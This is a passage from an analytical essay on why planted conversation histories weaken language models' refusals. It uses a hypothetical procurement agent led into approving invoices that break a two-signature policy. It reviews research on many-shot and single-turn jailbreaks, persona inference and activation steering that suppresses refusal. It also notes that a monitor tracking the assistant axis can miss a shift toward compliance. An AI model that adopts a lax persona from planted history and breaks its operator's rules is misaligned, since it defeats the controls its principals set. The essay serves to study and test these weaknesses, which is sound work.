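When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets its height, and α measures how fast the model learns from further demonstrations. Anil and colleagues tracked both during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised C, so the model became less likely to give a harmful reply to a request with no earlier demonstrations, but it did not reduce α. Training on long compliant histories gave the same result. In the invented example, this corresponds to a lower prior with the same rate of learning from each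 demonstration.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a formula derived directly from Bayes' rule. Let ρ⁺ be the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour and ρ⁻ that of the alternative, and let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probabilities that the two assign to each example. After n examples, the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

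log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

K measures how much each example counts. Arora and colleagues fitted this law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning reduced the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still raised the probability close to 1.

In this law the evidence grows in proportion to n, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' formula later examples count for less. Curves of different shapes fit the data about equally well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average normalised error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and between 0.160 and 0.168 for three alternatives that do not assume Bayesian learning. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

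In small models trained on artificial sequences, they found that a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior. Direct preference optimisation also changed the probabilities that the models assigned to individual examples, and all four laws then fitted less well. This suggests that preference optimisation could change how much a demonstration counts as evidence.

### Harmless and harmful demonstrations

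If the model learns a rule from the transcript, it matters which rule. "The assistant does what the user asks" covers every earlier request, so three correctly signed invoices should weaken the procurement agent's refusal as much as three breaches. "The assistant approves invoices that break the policy" covers only the breaches. Dai and Patel tested this distinction by setting three hypotheses against one another:

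- **Total count:** only the total number of compliant demonstrations matters, whether they are harmless or harmful.
- **Harmful count:** only the harmful demonstrations matter, because a model that already answers harmless questions learns nothing from seeing them answered.
- **Joint count:** both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless demonstrations may add to the effect of the harmful ones or reduce it.

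Dai and Patel inserted between 4 and 128 demonstrations as earlier turns in the conversation, then asked one of 1,404 harmful questions. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed had written the compliant replies, so these were planted histories. With no demonstrations, compliance was 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7% for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Dai and Patel replaced harmless demonstrations with harmful ones while keeping the total number fixed. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance changed significantly at every total, so the total alone does not determine compliance in these models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmful share had a detectable effect at most totals when the harmless demonstrations were ordinary chat, but at no total when they were harmless rewrites of the harmful questions.

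To separate the two remaining hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones, N_b. They then fitted

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

A β₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis. Harmless demonstrations raise harmful compliance if β₂ is positive and lower it if β₂ is negative. For each β₂, the table shows the factor by which 31 harmless demonstrations multiply the odds of compliance, calculated using natural logarithms.

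| Model | β₂ | Factor for 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning | +0.0919 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after preference optimisation | −0.0114 | 0.96 (not significant) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, final version | −0.0118 | 0.96 (not significant) |

The negative values are a problem for any general rule of complying, because under such a rule harmless demonstrations should never make a model refuse more. Order can't explain these values either. The harmless demonstrations always came first in these runs, so adding more did not separate the harmful ones from the test question. Dai and Patel repeated their comparisons of harmful shares with two other sets of harmless questions. One contained safe questions that merely look dangerous, and the other was the set of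 rewrites, which matched the harmful questions more closely in style and length. The trends were the same, so topic and length are unlikely explanations.

The Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested refused less after harmless examples, but most of those prompts assigned a secret role. The ordinary earlier turns that Dai and Patel used are much closer to the procurement agent's log.

A Bayesian learner could produce all three patterns, depending on which kinds of assistant it compares. An assistant that answers everything and one that refuses only harmful questions would both answer a harmless question. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't favor either hypothesis, which matches the result for the final version of OLMo. For harmless answers to count against harmful compliance, the model must compare broader alternatives, such as an ordinary helpful assistant and one whose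 conversations are full of harmful requests. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona in Llama and Gemma. This explanation relies less on a rule about requests and more on an inference about character.

The three versions of OLMo show that training can change what a demonstration is evidence for. Preference optimisation removed the effect of harmless demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered overall compliance without restoring that effect. This qualifies the 2024 results, in which safety training changed only the prior, and agrees with the hint from Arora and colleagues' small models. Harmful demonstrations, however, still raised compliance in the final version of OLMo.

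GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate barely changed even with 128 demonstrations. A low prior does not obviously explain this, because the model complied 10.3% of the time without demonstrations, which corresponds to log-odds of only −2.2. Each demonstration would therefore have to provide almost no evidence for complying. Dai and Patel suspect that the model's developer trained it to resist long harmful histories. But the average rate could be misleading, because a model that always answered a tenth of the questions and had extremely low log-odds of answering the rest would produce much the same flat curve.

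### Copying the format without complying

A model can learn from demonstrations without learning to comply. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated reply with a fixed phrase, either the neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful promise to help, and counted how often the model copied it. They measured compliance in separate runs without the phrase.

Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral phrase 86% to 92% of the time, whatever the share of harmful demonstrations, but its compliance depended heavily on that share. When 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, compliance was 10.5 percentage points below the cold rate, and when 48 were harmful, it was 17.0 points above. When half were harmful, Llama copied the phrase into 86.9% of its refusals. So it had learned from the transcript in every condition, but what it learned about format did not determine whether it complied.

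Gemma-4-31B did almost the opposite. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points, while it copied the neutral phrase less than 3% of the time. It copied the promise to help in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that once Gemma refuses, the refusal overrides the format it has seen. Including the promise in the demonstrations lowered Gemma's compliance by 19 to 23 points but raised Llama's and OLMo's by 9 to 16 points.

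This means the procurement agent could reply in the same layout as the morning's approvals without having learned to approve. A tester should score the agent's decision about the invoice and record the layout separately.

### Why recent demonstrations count for more

Dai and Patel found that the order of demonstrations can make a large difference to compliance, which the formulas so far don't predict because they depend only on the number of demonstrations. They arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came last, just before the test question, lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Placing the harmful demonstrations last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but order hardly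 affected GPT-OSS-20B.

With 16 harmful demonstrations among 64, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in the other orders. Its cold rate was 22.4%, so an unfavourable order could remove nearly all of the effect. With 48 harmful demonstrations, alternating them with the harmless ones produced slightly more compliance than putting them last (72.5% against 68.3%). Both of these orders placed some harmful demonstrations close to the test question.

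The Bayesian account can accommodate recency if older evidence fades. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested this with sequences of 100 die rolls or random numbers whose underlying distribution changed halfway through. Their model shrinks the existing belief before each update. For two hypotheses, this amounts to

new log-odds = λ · old log-odds + new evidence

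An observation from k steps back counts for λ^k of its original weight, so λ = 1 means perfect memory. The best-fitting λ was below 1 for every tested version of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Forgetting makes sense when a die can change, so these tasks may exaggerate how much the models forget. But *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also found that slightly discounting older flips described a model's estimates over 100 coin flips better than perfect memory did.

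A discount reproduces the ranking of Dai and Patel's arrangements. If λ is 0.8 (an invented value), and each harmful demonstration supplies one unit of evidence and each harmless one none, then placing the 32 harmful demonstrations last leaves 5.0 units at the test question. Alternating leaves 2.2 units, placing them in the middle leaves 0.14, and placing them first leaves almost nothing. The discount also explains why placing them in the middle was hardly better than placing them first.

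However, so strong a discount conflicts with other results. The total could never exceed 1/(1 − λ), or 5 units, so demonstrations beyond the first twenty or so would add almost nothing. Yet Anil and colleagues extended their transcripts to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in harmful replies. The discount would also apply to the prior, so any long conversation, however innocent, would pull a model towards complying half the time. Forgetting must therefore slow down for older material and leave what the model learned in training largely intact. No simple formula yet accounts for both the order and the number of demonstrations.

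Long agent runs may be a further problem for this account. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models changed their beliefs in multi-round games with the changes Bayes' rule required. The models could update in an approximately Bayesian way, but they did so less well as the interaction went on. A curve fitted to the procurement agent's first ten invoices may therefore not predict well how it handles the two-hundredth.

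### Predictions for the procurement agent

If this explanation is right, more breaches should have a larger effect, with diminishing returns. In the tester's results, the approval rate was 31% when the small invoices were only listed and 50% when three approvals were planted. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of approvals, twelve should raise the log-odds of approval by 1.60 instead of 0.80, bringing the rate to about 69%. The comparison needs a new baseline that lists all twelve invoices, because adding invoices also changes the transcript's length and topic. A rate that stays at 50% after twelve approvals would count against this form of the explanation.

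If the model learns a pattern from the transcript and gives more weight to recent examples, three breaches just before the large invoice should weaken refusal more than the same three breaches followed by a dozen correctly signed invoices. If the model is instead losing track of the two-signature rule, refusal should be weaker after the dozen invoices, because they put the rule further back in the transcript. Comparing the two cases can therefore help to distinguish these explanations, including in agents that imitate the actions in their own logs.

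Earlier compliance should also affect similar requests more than dissimilar ones. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make the model comply with requests for deception, but demonstrations from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. A Bayesian learner would behave this way, because examples from one category fit a narrow rule as well as a broad one, while varied examples rule out the narrow one. Approving three single-signature invoices should therefore raise the chance that a model approves a fourth, larger invoice much more than the chance that it agrees to exceed a spending limit.

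The learned-rule explanation also implies that it should matter little which speaker the compliant replies are attributed to. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, so that the harmful answers appeared under the user's label. The model's rate of learning from demonstrations hardly changed, and the attack seemed to become more effective. This suggests, though not decisively, that the model is following a learned pattern rather than staying consistent with its own earlier replies. With other substitute labels, the model's internal representations of those labels came to resemble its representations of the usual ones as the demonstrations accumulated. After a hundred exchanges, a model may in effect have learned which label marks its own turns.

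### A large effect after one earlier turn

In the many-shot experiments, a few demonstrations often had little effect. But Meincke and colleagues raised compliance from 47% to 83% with one earlier exchange in which the model granted an easier request of the same kind. It is unclear whether a learned rule can explain such a large increase from one example.

The size of the jump alone doesn't rule out this explanation. The increase is 1.71 in log-odds, and a cold rate of 47% is close to the steepest part of the logistic curve. The first demonstration also has a larger effect than any later one. Setting γ to 1.71 reproduces the result, but one free parameter can always fit one number. With the square-root curve and this γ, a model with a prior of −4 would reach a 50% compliance rate after five or six demonstrations. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but Llama-3.1-70B adopted a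 personality after a few, and larger models learned faster from demonstrations in Anil and colleagues' tests. Current models might need only one or two.

The pilot study's result is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests about a restricted drug rose from 0.7% to 100% after one exchange. Even if we treat the 100% as 99%, this is an increase of about 9.5 in log-odds. In the invented example, where the evidence from N demonstrations equals the square root of N, an increase that large would take about 91 demonstrations.

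Demonstrations need not all be equally informative, of course, and a very close precedent could be worth dozens of loosely related ones. But Bayes' rule limits how much a single precedent can prove. Let C stand for an assistant that would grant the test request, and e for its having granted the easier one. Then

P(C|e) = P(e|C)·P(C) / P(e) ≤ P(C) / P(e)

The compliance rate after the precedent cannot exceed the cold rate for the test request divided by the cold rate for the easier one. If a model nearly always grants the easier request, seeing it do so again adds little information. For 47% to become 83%, the models would have to grant the easier request no more than about 57% of the time. For 0.7% to become 100%, GPT-4o mini would have to grant it no more than 0.7% of the time. That is hard to believe, because the group obtained the first reply for such exchanges by sampling the model once,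 and that single sample would have had at most a 0.7% chance of being compliant.

The limit applies only if the model accurately predicts its own cold behaviour, which it may not. Safety training changes how a model behaves without necessarily teaching it to predict that behaviour, so the model could treat an ordinary concession as a sign of an unusually compliant assistant. A detailed reply may also be more surprising than compliance alone. A learned rule could therefore still contribute to the effect, but this explanation needs assumptions that the many-shot experiments did not test.

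In Jordan's study, one harmless factual answer made GPT-5 mini comply less. A rule of doing whatever the user asks does not explain this result either. The model would have to have learned a narrower rule, such as sticking to facts.

The effect of a single turn also seems to be shrinking. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that persuasion had markedly weaker effects in the newer models than in the pilot. If these effects depend on in-context learning, improvements in it should have made them stronger, so something else in the newer models, perhaps their safety training, must have outweighed those improvements.

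The tester can easily apply the same limit to the procurement agent by running the three small invoices in fresh sessions, with no planted replies, and counting how often the agent approves all three. Those approvals can raise approval of the large invoice from 31% to 50% purely as evidence only if they occur in at most 62% of sessions. If the agent approves all three in 90% of sessions, evidence alone can raise approval of the large invoice to only about 34%, and most of the rise needs another explanation.

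## Whether the model infers that it is playing a compliant character

According to the persona explanation, the procurement agent infers from the morning's approvals that it is playing a lax clerk, and it approves the large invoice because such a clerk would.

In symbols, let c stand for a possible character and T for the transcript:

P(refusal | request, T) = Σ P(refusal | request, c) · P(c | T)

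P(c | T) ∝ P(c) · P(reply 1 | request 1, c) · P(reply 2 | request 2, c) · …

Each character has its own chance of refusing, and the model's chance of refusing is the average of these, weighted by how probable each character is. A character becomes more probable if it would have been likely to write the earlier replies.

The same equations describe a learned rule of complying if c stands for the rule instead of a character, so an S-shaped rise in compliance fits both explanations. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes the overlap explicit by treating a persona as a hidden task, the statements the persona would make as samples from that task, and the transcript as accumulating evidence about which task applies. The limit on how much evidence one precedent can provide also applies to both explanations, provided the model predicts its own behaviour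 accurately.

### The Assistant as a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is the fullest statement of the background theory. During pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, it learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, which gives it a distribution over personas. Later training on chat examples raises the probability of personas that would have given the same replies to the same inputs. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues argue that many harmful demonstrations have their effect because they provide "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

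Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from training rather than from transcripts. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. In both cases the training data covered one narrow habit, and the model picked up other traits of the sort of person who might have that habit. Researchers have also found directions in models' activations for traits such as sycophancy, and examples in the transcript can shift activations either way along these directions, as can training data and system prompts.

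A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benign after training on such code would also have seemed to support the theory. One of the three authors replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that the bird names leave much less room for a second interpretation. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

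The objection applies to the procurement agent. A clerk who passes three invoices with one signature might be lax, or might be conscientious but working at a company where nobody enforces the rule. The conscientious clerk would still be careful about everything else. If a tester decides which clerk the agent was playing only after seeing the results, the persona explanation can fit any result.

### The breadth test

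A character affects more than one kind of decision, and this is what separates the persona explanation from a narrow rule. Suppose the agent could be playing only a strict clerk or a lax one. If the approvals influence it solely by making the lax clerk more probable, then for any behaviour b

rise in P(b) = rise in P(lax) × [ P(b | lax) − P(b | strict) ]

The rise in P(lax) alone must therefore account for every change in the agent's behaviour. In this invented example, a strict clerk would approve the large invoice 10% of the time and a lax clerk 90%. The agent approved it 31% of the time when the user only listed the small invoices and 50% after planted approvals, so P(lax) must have risen from about 26% to 50%. The other rows follow from these two values of P(lax).

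| Behaviour | Strict clerk | Lax clerk | Invoices only listed | After planted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the large invoice | 10% | 90% | 31% | 50% |
| Exceeds a spending limit on request | 5% | 60% | 19% | 33% |
| Calls financial controls a formality when asked | 2% | 40% | 12% | 21% |
| Adds up an invoice correctly | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A narrow rule about signatures would change only the first row. A broad rule of doing whatever the user asks would change the first two, so finding that the agent also gives in to unrelated forbidden requests is not enough to show that it has adopted a persona. The third row matters most because stating an opinion about financial controls is not an act of compliance, so neither rule would change it. A change in tone could also be evidence of a persona, for instance if the agent's summaries of supplier contracts became breezier and stopped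 mentioning missing clauses. The last row checks whether the transcript simply makes the agent worse at everything.

The tester can estimate the middle columns by explicitly telling the agent to act as a strict clerk and then as a lax one. Doing this before the main experiment also answers the commenter's objection, because the predictions are recorded in advance.

### Whole characters from a few facts

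The closest thing to a published breadth test uses biographical facts instead of earlier compliance. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put questions and answers about Adolf Hitler into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each answer was true and harmless by itself, such as his birthplace or taste in music, and none named him. They then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name and year of birth, and five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question in its own conversation, after the same facts, and repeated it 20 times.

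After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. After about ten, its alignment score on the unrelated questions had dropped from about 92 to 53 out of 100, and with 32 facts it was between 20 and 30. GPT-4.1 took on the identity in at most about 90% of answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. No fact in the transcript concerned politics or ethics, so a rule copied from the examples would not produce these answers. The model must have used the facts to identify Hitler and then drawn on what else it had learned about him.

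The size of the drop depended on the questions. On a wider set of 38, Llama's average score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference on many of the added questions. Similarly, a tester who picks behaviours on which strict and lax clerks hardly differ will see a change in few of them, whatever the agent has inferred.

One of the results shows that a model can adopt a character very quickly. In the *Terminator* films, the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt set the year to 1984, GPT-4.1 adopted the evil version in about 44% of answers after a single example. The date was also evidence, so the example alone does not account for this result. Still, the learned-rule account does not easily explain large jumps in compliance after one earlier turn. A familiar character could explain them, because the model may need very little evidence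 to identify it.

The method also failed on several datasets. Transcripts with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or archaic bird names produced essentially no change of persona, although training on the same datasets had changed models' behaviour. The bird-name result had been the strongest evidence against the commenter's objection, so the best evidence for persona inference in training does not carry over to transcripts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a transcript can evoke only coherent characters well represented in the pre-training data.

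It is unclear whether a lax clerk counts as such a character. Careless officials are common in fiction and news reports, but three approvals identify a careless official much less precisely than a birthplace and a favourite composer identify a famous man.

A persona can also be narrower than the breadth test assumes. Berczi and colleagues mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers and put a tag around the facts. The model then took on the persona when the final question carried the tag, and behaved much as usual when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed the result. In the procurement agent's log, the invoice format could act as such a tag. The agent might act as a lax clerk when it receives an invoice, but as a careful assistant when someone asks for its views on financial controls. The tester should therefore put some questions in the invoice format,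 because otherwise the test could miss a persona tied to that format.

### Knowing role-play

A model that reads a series of biographical answers may recognise a guessing game and play along, which would mean it has inferred what the user wants rather than who it is. Berczi and colleagues report early signs of both, since the model showed awareness that it was imitating someone in some answers but not in others.

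Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. For 15 historical personas, they applied it to false statements the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's presumed belief that an invisible aether carries light, and to false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Given a system prompt or a set of biographical facts, the model spoke in character, but the probe still scored the figure's false beliefs close to other falsehoods. Those beliefs scored slightly higher than the matched statements, and unrelated facts of the same length did not produce this difference.

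Models playing these characters also usually abandoned the characters' false beliefs when questioned. The researchers wrote a figure's false belief into the conversation as the model's own statement, then asked the model whether it was sure. A version of Llama fine-tuned on 300 in-character exchanges stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time, and the rate was lower still when the character was established only by a prompt or by facts in the transcript. By comparison, models that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad medical advice defended their false claims 56% of the time.

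For refusal, this weakens the objection more than it supports it, because an agent that knowingly plays a lax clerk still pays the invoice. However, a persona taken from the transcript is probably shallow, and a simple challenge such as "Does this meet the two-signature policy?" might dislodge it. A correction after the challenge would not by itself show that the model had adopted a persona, because Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing chatbots often corrected themselves when challenged, even though they had no history of violations from which to infer a character.

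An invoice log also looks less like a game than a string of first-person trivia does, because nobody in it seems to be asking the agent to pretend. The role-play objection therefore applies more strongly to the biographical experiments than to the invoice case they are meant to explain.

### When the transcript contradicts an instruction

The procurement agent has been told to require two signatures, so any character it infers has to override an explicit instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this kind of conflict in 13 models. A user told the model how to answer every question, between 1 and 50 planted replies didn't follow that instruction, and the user then asked a new question. In two conditions, the instruction concerned a persona. In one, the user asked for a casual style with emojis and the planted replies were formal and academic. In the other,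 the styles were reversed.

Those two conditions were among eight that required full-length replies. In these eight, models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average. The rate fell to 50% or below after one planted reply for Hermes-4 70B, 22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43 for GPT-5.2. But the eight also included instructions to translate into Russian when the planted replies were in French, and to write JavaScript when they were in Python. A preference for French reveals little about a speaker's character, so the study shows that planted replies can override an instruction, but not that they do so through a persona.

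Its results on short, fixed answers are more suggestive. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions 87% of the time when the required sentence fitted its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, and 6% when it had to state the opposite. We would expect this gap if the model began with a strong prior for a helpful and truthful character. Seven of the other models showed a gap of three points or less, so the trained character does not protect instruction-following in this way in every model.

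Hermes-4's written reasoning shows that a transcript can prompt different inferences. When it was told to say that it hated being helpful, but was shown eight replies saying the reverse, it reasoned that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements, which is an inference about what sort of assistant it is. In a translation task, it decided that the user had probably given the instruction by mistake. In a third case, it resolved to follow the instruction but then copied the planted answer anyway. A tester who records only the final output can't tell these three runs apart.

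Camassa and Shiller also asked each model, just before the last question, to predict whether it would follow the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would in 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%, so its self-description matched the planted replies and its behaviour did not. The breadth test should therefore count an agent's decisions as well as record its stated values, because an agent could call itself lax after reading its log and still send the large invoice back.

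A character's influence on a model may also weaken over a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more willing than ordinary models to follow harmful requests. As the conversation went on, they refused more and behaved more like models with no persona. Similarly, an agent that approved three bad invoices and then handled routine work for three hours might become more likely to reject bad invoices again.

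### The assistant axis

A tester with access to the model's activations can try to observe the character directly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for every role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and evaluator at the other, and the model's ordinary Assistant persona sat close to that second end. They defined the assistant axis at each layer as

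assistant axis = mean activation as the Assistant − mean activation across the other roles

Position on this axis affects refusal. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona drew harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Lu and colleagues then set a floor τ on the activation h along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

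If an activation's component along the axis is below the floor, the formula raises it to the floor. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

The evidence that a history of compliance leads the model to infer a compliant character is weaker. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone did not determine the outcome, since the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from that end but the demon gave more harmful replies. The role prompt was still in the transcript at the second turn, so it could have affected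 the second reply directly.

In longer conversations, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. This fits poorly with a theory in which evidence about character accumulates over many turns. Conversations about feelings or the model's own nature moved it away from the Assistant end, while it stayed within the normal range throughout coding and writing tasks.

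Processing invoices resembles the coding tasks, so the procurement agent would probably look like a normal Assistant on this axis all morning, but it could still be playing a lax clerk. Zhong and Li computed a direction for a compliant persona and found it almost perpendicular to the assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 would mean the same direction. A model can apparently become much more compliant without becoming less like an assistant, and a monitor that tracks only this axis could miss the change.

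### Steering a model towards compliance

The most direct evidence that a persona can control refusal comes from Zhong and Li's experiment with that compliant direction. To find it, they gave each model eight system instructions that called for a compliant character and eight that called for the opposite, paired each instruction with 15 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They then added the direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 forbidden prompts, and in some runs removed it again by projection.

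| Share of prompts refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Steered towards compliance | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steered, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Steered, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steered, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery to 96.8% mostly confirms that cancelling the steering cancels its effect, because Zhong and Li removed the direction at layer 20 immediately after adding it there. Removal at layer 22 is more informative, because the steering had passed through two more layers and the random control is also listed at that layer. Refusals in Llama still recovered to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% for the random direction. Removal at layer 24 restored only 49.8%.

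Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction. In Llama, adding it at an early layer left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal under a compliant persona, but the persona keeps it from reaching the output. The compliant direction was not close to the opposite of the refusal direction (their cosine in Llama was −0.18), so the steering did not simply subtract refusal.

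This result has serious limits. In Llama, 56.2% of the steered replies were degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken, and only 42.2% were classed as getting round the refusal. Both models are small. The direction came from instructions to be compliant, so it may represent willingness to do as told rather than a character with other traits, and Zhong and Li did not check whether steering along it changed the models' stated values. Above all, the experiment included no earlier turns. To connect the result to the procurement agent, someone would have to show that planted approvals strengthen this direction and that removing the direction afterwards restores refusal.

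The result may not extend to every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a persona direction from OLMo-3 and changed its decision on one of 100 requests. Removing random directions changed none, and removing a direction linked to the model's judgement of the request changed twelve. This suggests that persona has little to do with ordinary refusals in OLMo-3. It does not contradict Zhong and Li outright, because nobody had first steered the model towards compliance, and removing a persona that a model isn't playing should change little.

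*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering depends on the model's existing persona. The same amount of steering along one direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95% when the prompt had assigned an evil persona, but compliance reached only 45% under the ordinary Assistant persona. The paper attributes the loss of refusals to the change of persona. However, the Assistant's replies to open-ended questions showed no trace of evil at any steering strength, so a model can comply with many harmful requests while its character looks unchanged by that measure.

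### If someone authorised the approvals

The persona explanation makes a further prediction, which concerns the reason for the earlier compliance. An approval counts as evidence of laxity only to the extent that a lax clerk was more likely to give it than a strict one:

evidence from one approval = log [ P(approves | lax) / P(approves | strict) ]

Suppose a lax clerk would pass a small invoice with only one signature 95% of the time, and a strict clerk would do so 20% of the time. Each approval then adds log 4.75, or 1.56, to the log-odds that the clerk is lax. Now suppose the transcript includes a message from the finance director that waives the second signature for these three invoices because a manager is on leave. A strict clerk might then pass each one perhaps 95% of the time and a lax clerk 99%, so each approval adds only 0.04. The agent's replies are the same in both transcripts,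 but with the waiver they should hardly affect its decision about the large invoice.

Developers already use this idea in a training method called inoculation prompting. They add instructions to the training examples that ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it no longer reflects badly on the model's character. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Models trained on the insecure code with prompts that explicitly requested it did not become broadly misaligned.

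The protection is incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), one inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the trained model had no system prompt, but some other prompts brought the rate back up to 13%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the unwanted behaviour in training, and found that the behaviour often appeared even when a later prompt negated the instruction. The behaviour depended more on the instruction's wording than on its meaning. If models process transcripts in the same way, a note saying that the finance director had refused a waiver might have almost the same effect as a note granting one.

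There appears to be no published test of whether authorising earlier compliance within a transcript protects later refusal. The test would be cheap to run on the procurement agent. The tester would place the waiver before the three planted approvals, limit it clearly to those invoices, and then submit the large one. The waiver might itself make the agent more or less strict, so the version in which the user only lists the small invoices needs the same message. The quantity of interest is how much the waiver shrinks the gap between the two versions:

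[ approvals − listed only ] without the waiver − [ approvals − listed only ] with the waiver

A third set of runs, with a note of the same length saying that the director refused the waiver, would show whether the agent responds to the message's meaning or just its vocabulary.

A positive result would count against the simplest learned rule, in which the agent copies the pairing of one signature with an approval and ignores the reason for it. It would not rule out a rule that takes the reason into account, such as approving whatever the finance director has waived. The waiver is therefore most useful alongside the breadth test. If the three approvals make the agent more dismissive of financial controls in general, and the waiver removes that change too, it would be hard to explain both with a rule about invoices.

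## Whether the model is keeping to what it has already done

The procurement agent might approve the large invoice only because it approved the three small ones. This would be consistency pressure, a tendency to make a new output agree with an earlier one because the model produced the earlier one itself. The earlier approvals would not matter as examples of a rule or as clues to the agent's character. Autoregressive consistency has a similar name but concerns how a single reply continues once it has begun.

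Consistency pressure should depend on the approvals being the model's own, while pattern learning should work about as well with another agent's. Consistency pressure should also need only one earlier act, since a refusal can contradict a single approval. It should also affect the model's answers to different questions that bear on the earlier decision. After approving an invoice with one signature, for example, the agent should be more likely to agree that one signature can be enough, even if nobody had raised that question before.

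The part of the effect that depends on ownership is

log-odds(approves | its own approvals) − log-odds(approves | another agent's identical approvals)

Suppose planted approvals raise the agent's approval rate from 31% to 50%, as in the earlier invented figures, but only to 40% when they are logged under another agent's name. The planted approvals then raise the log-odds of approval by 0.80 under the agent's own name and by 0.39 under the other agent's, so about half of their effect depends on whose name they are under.

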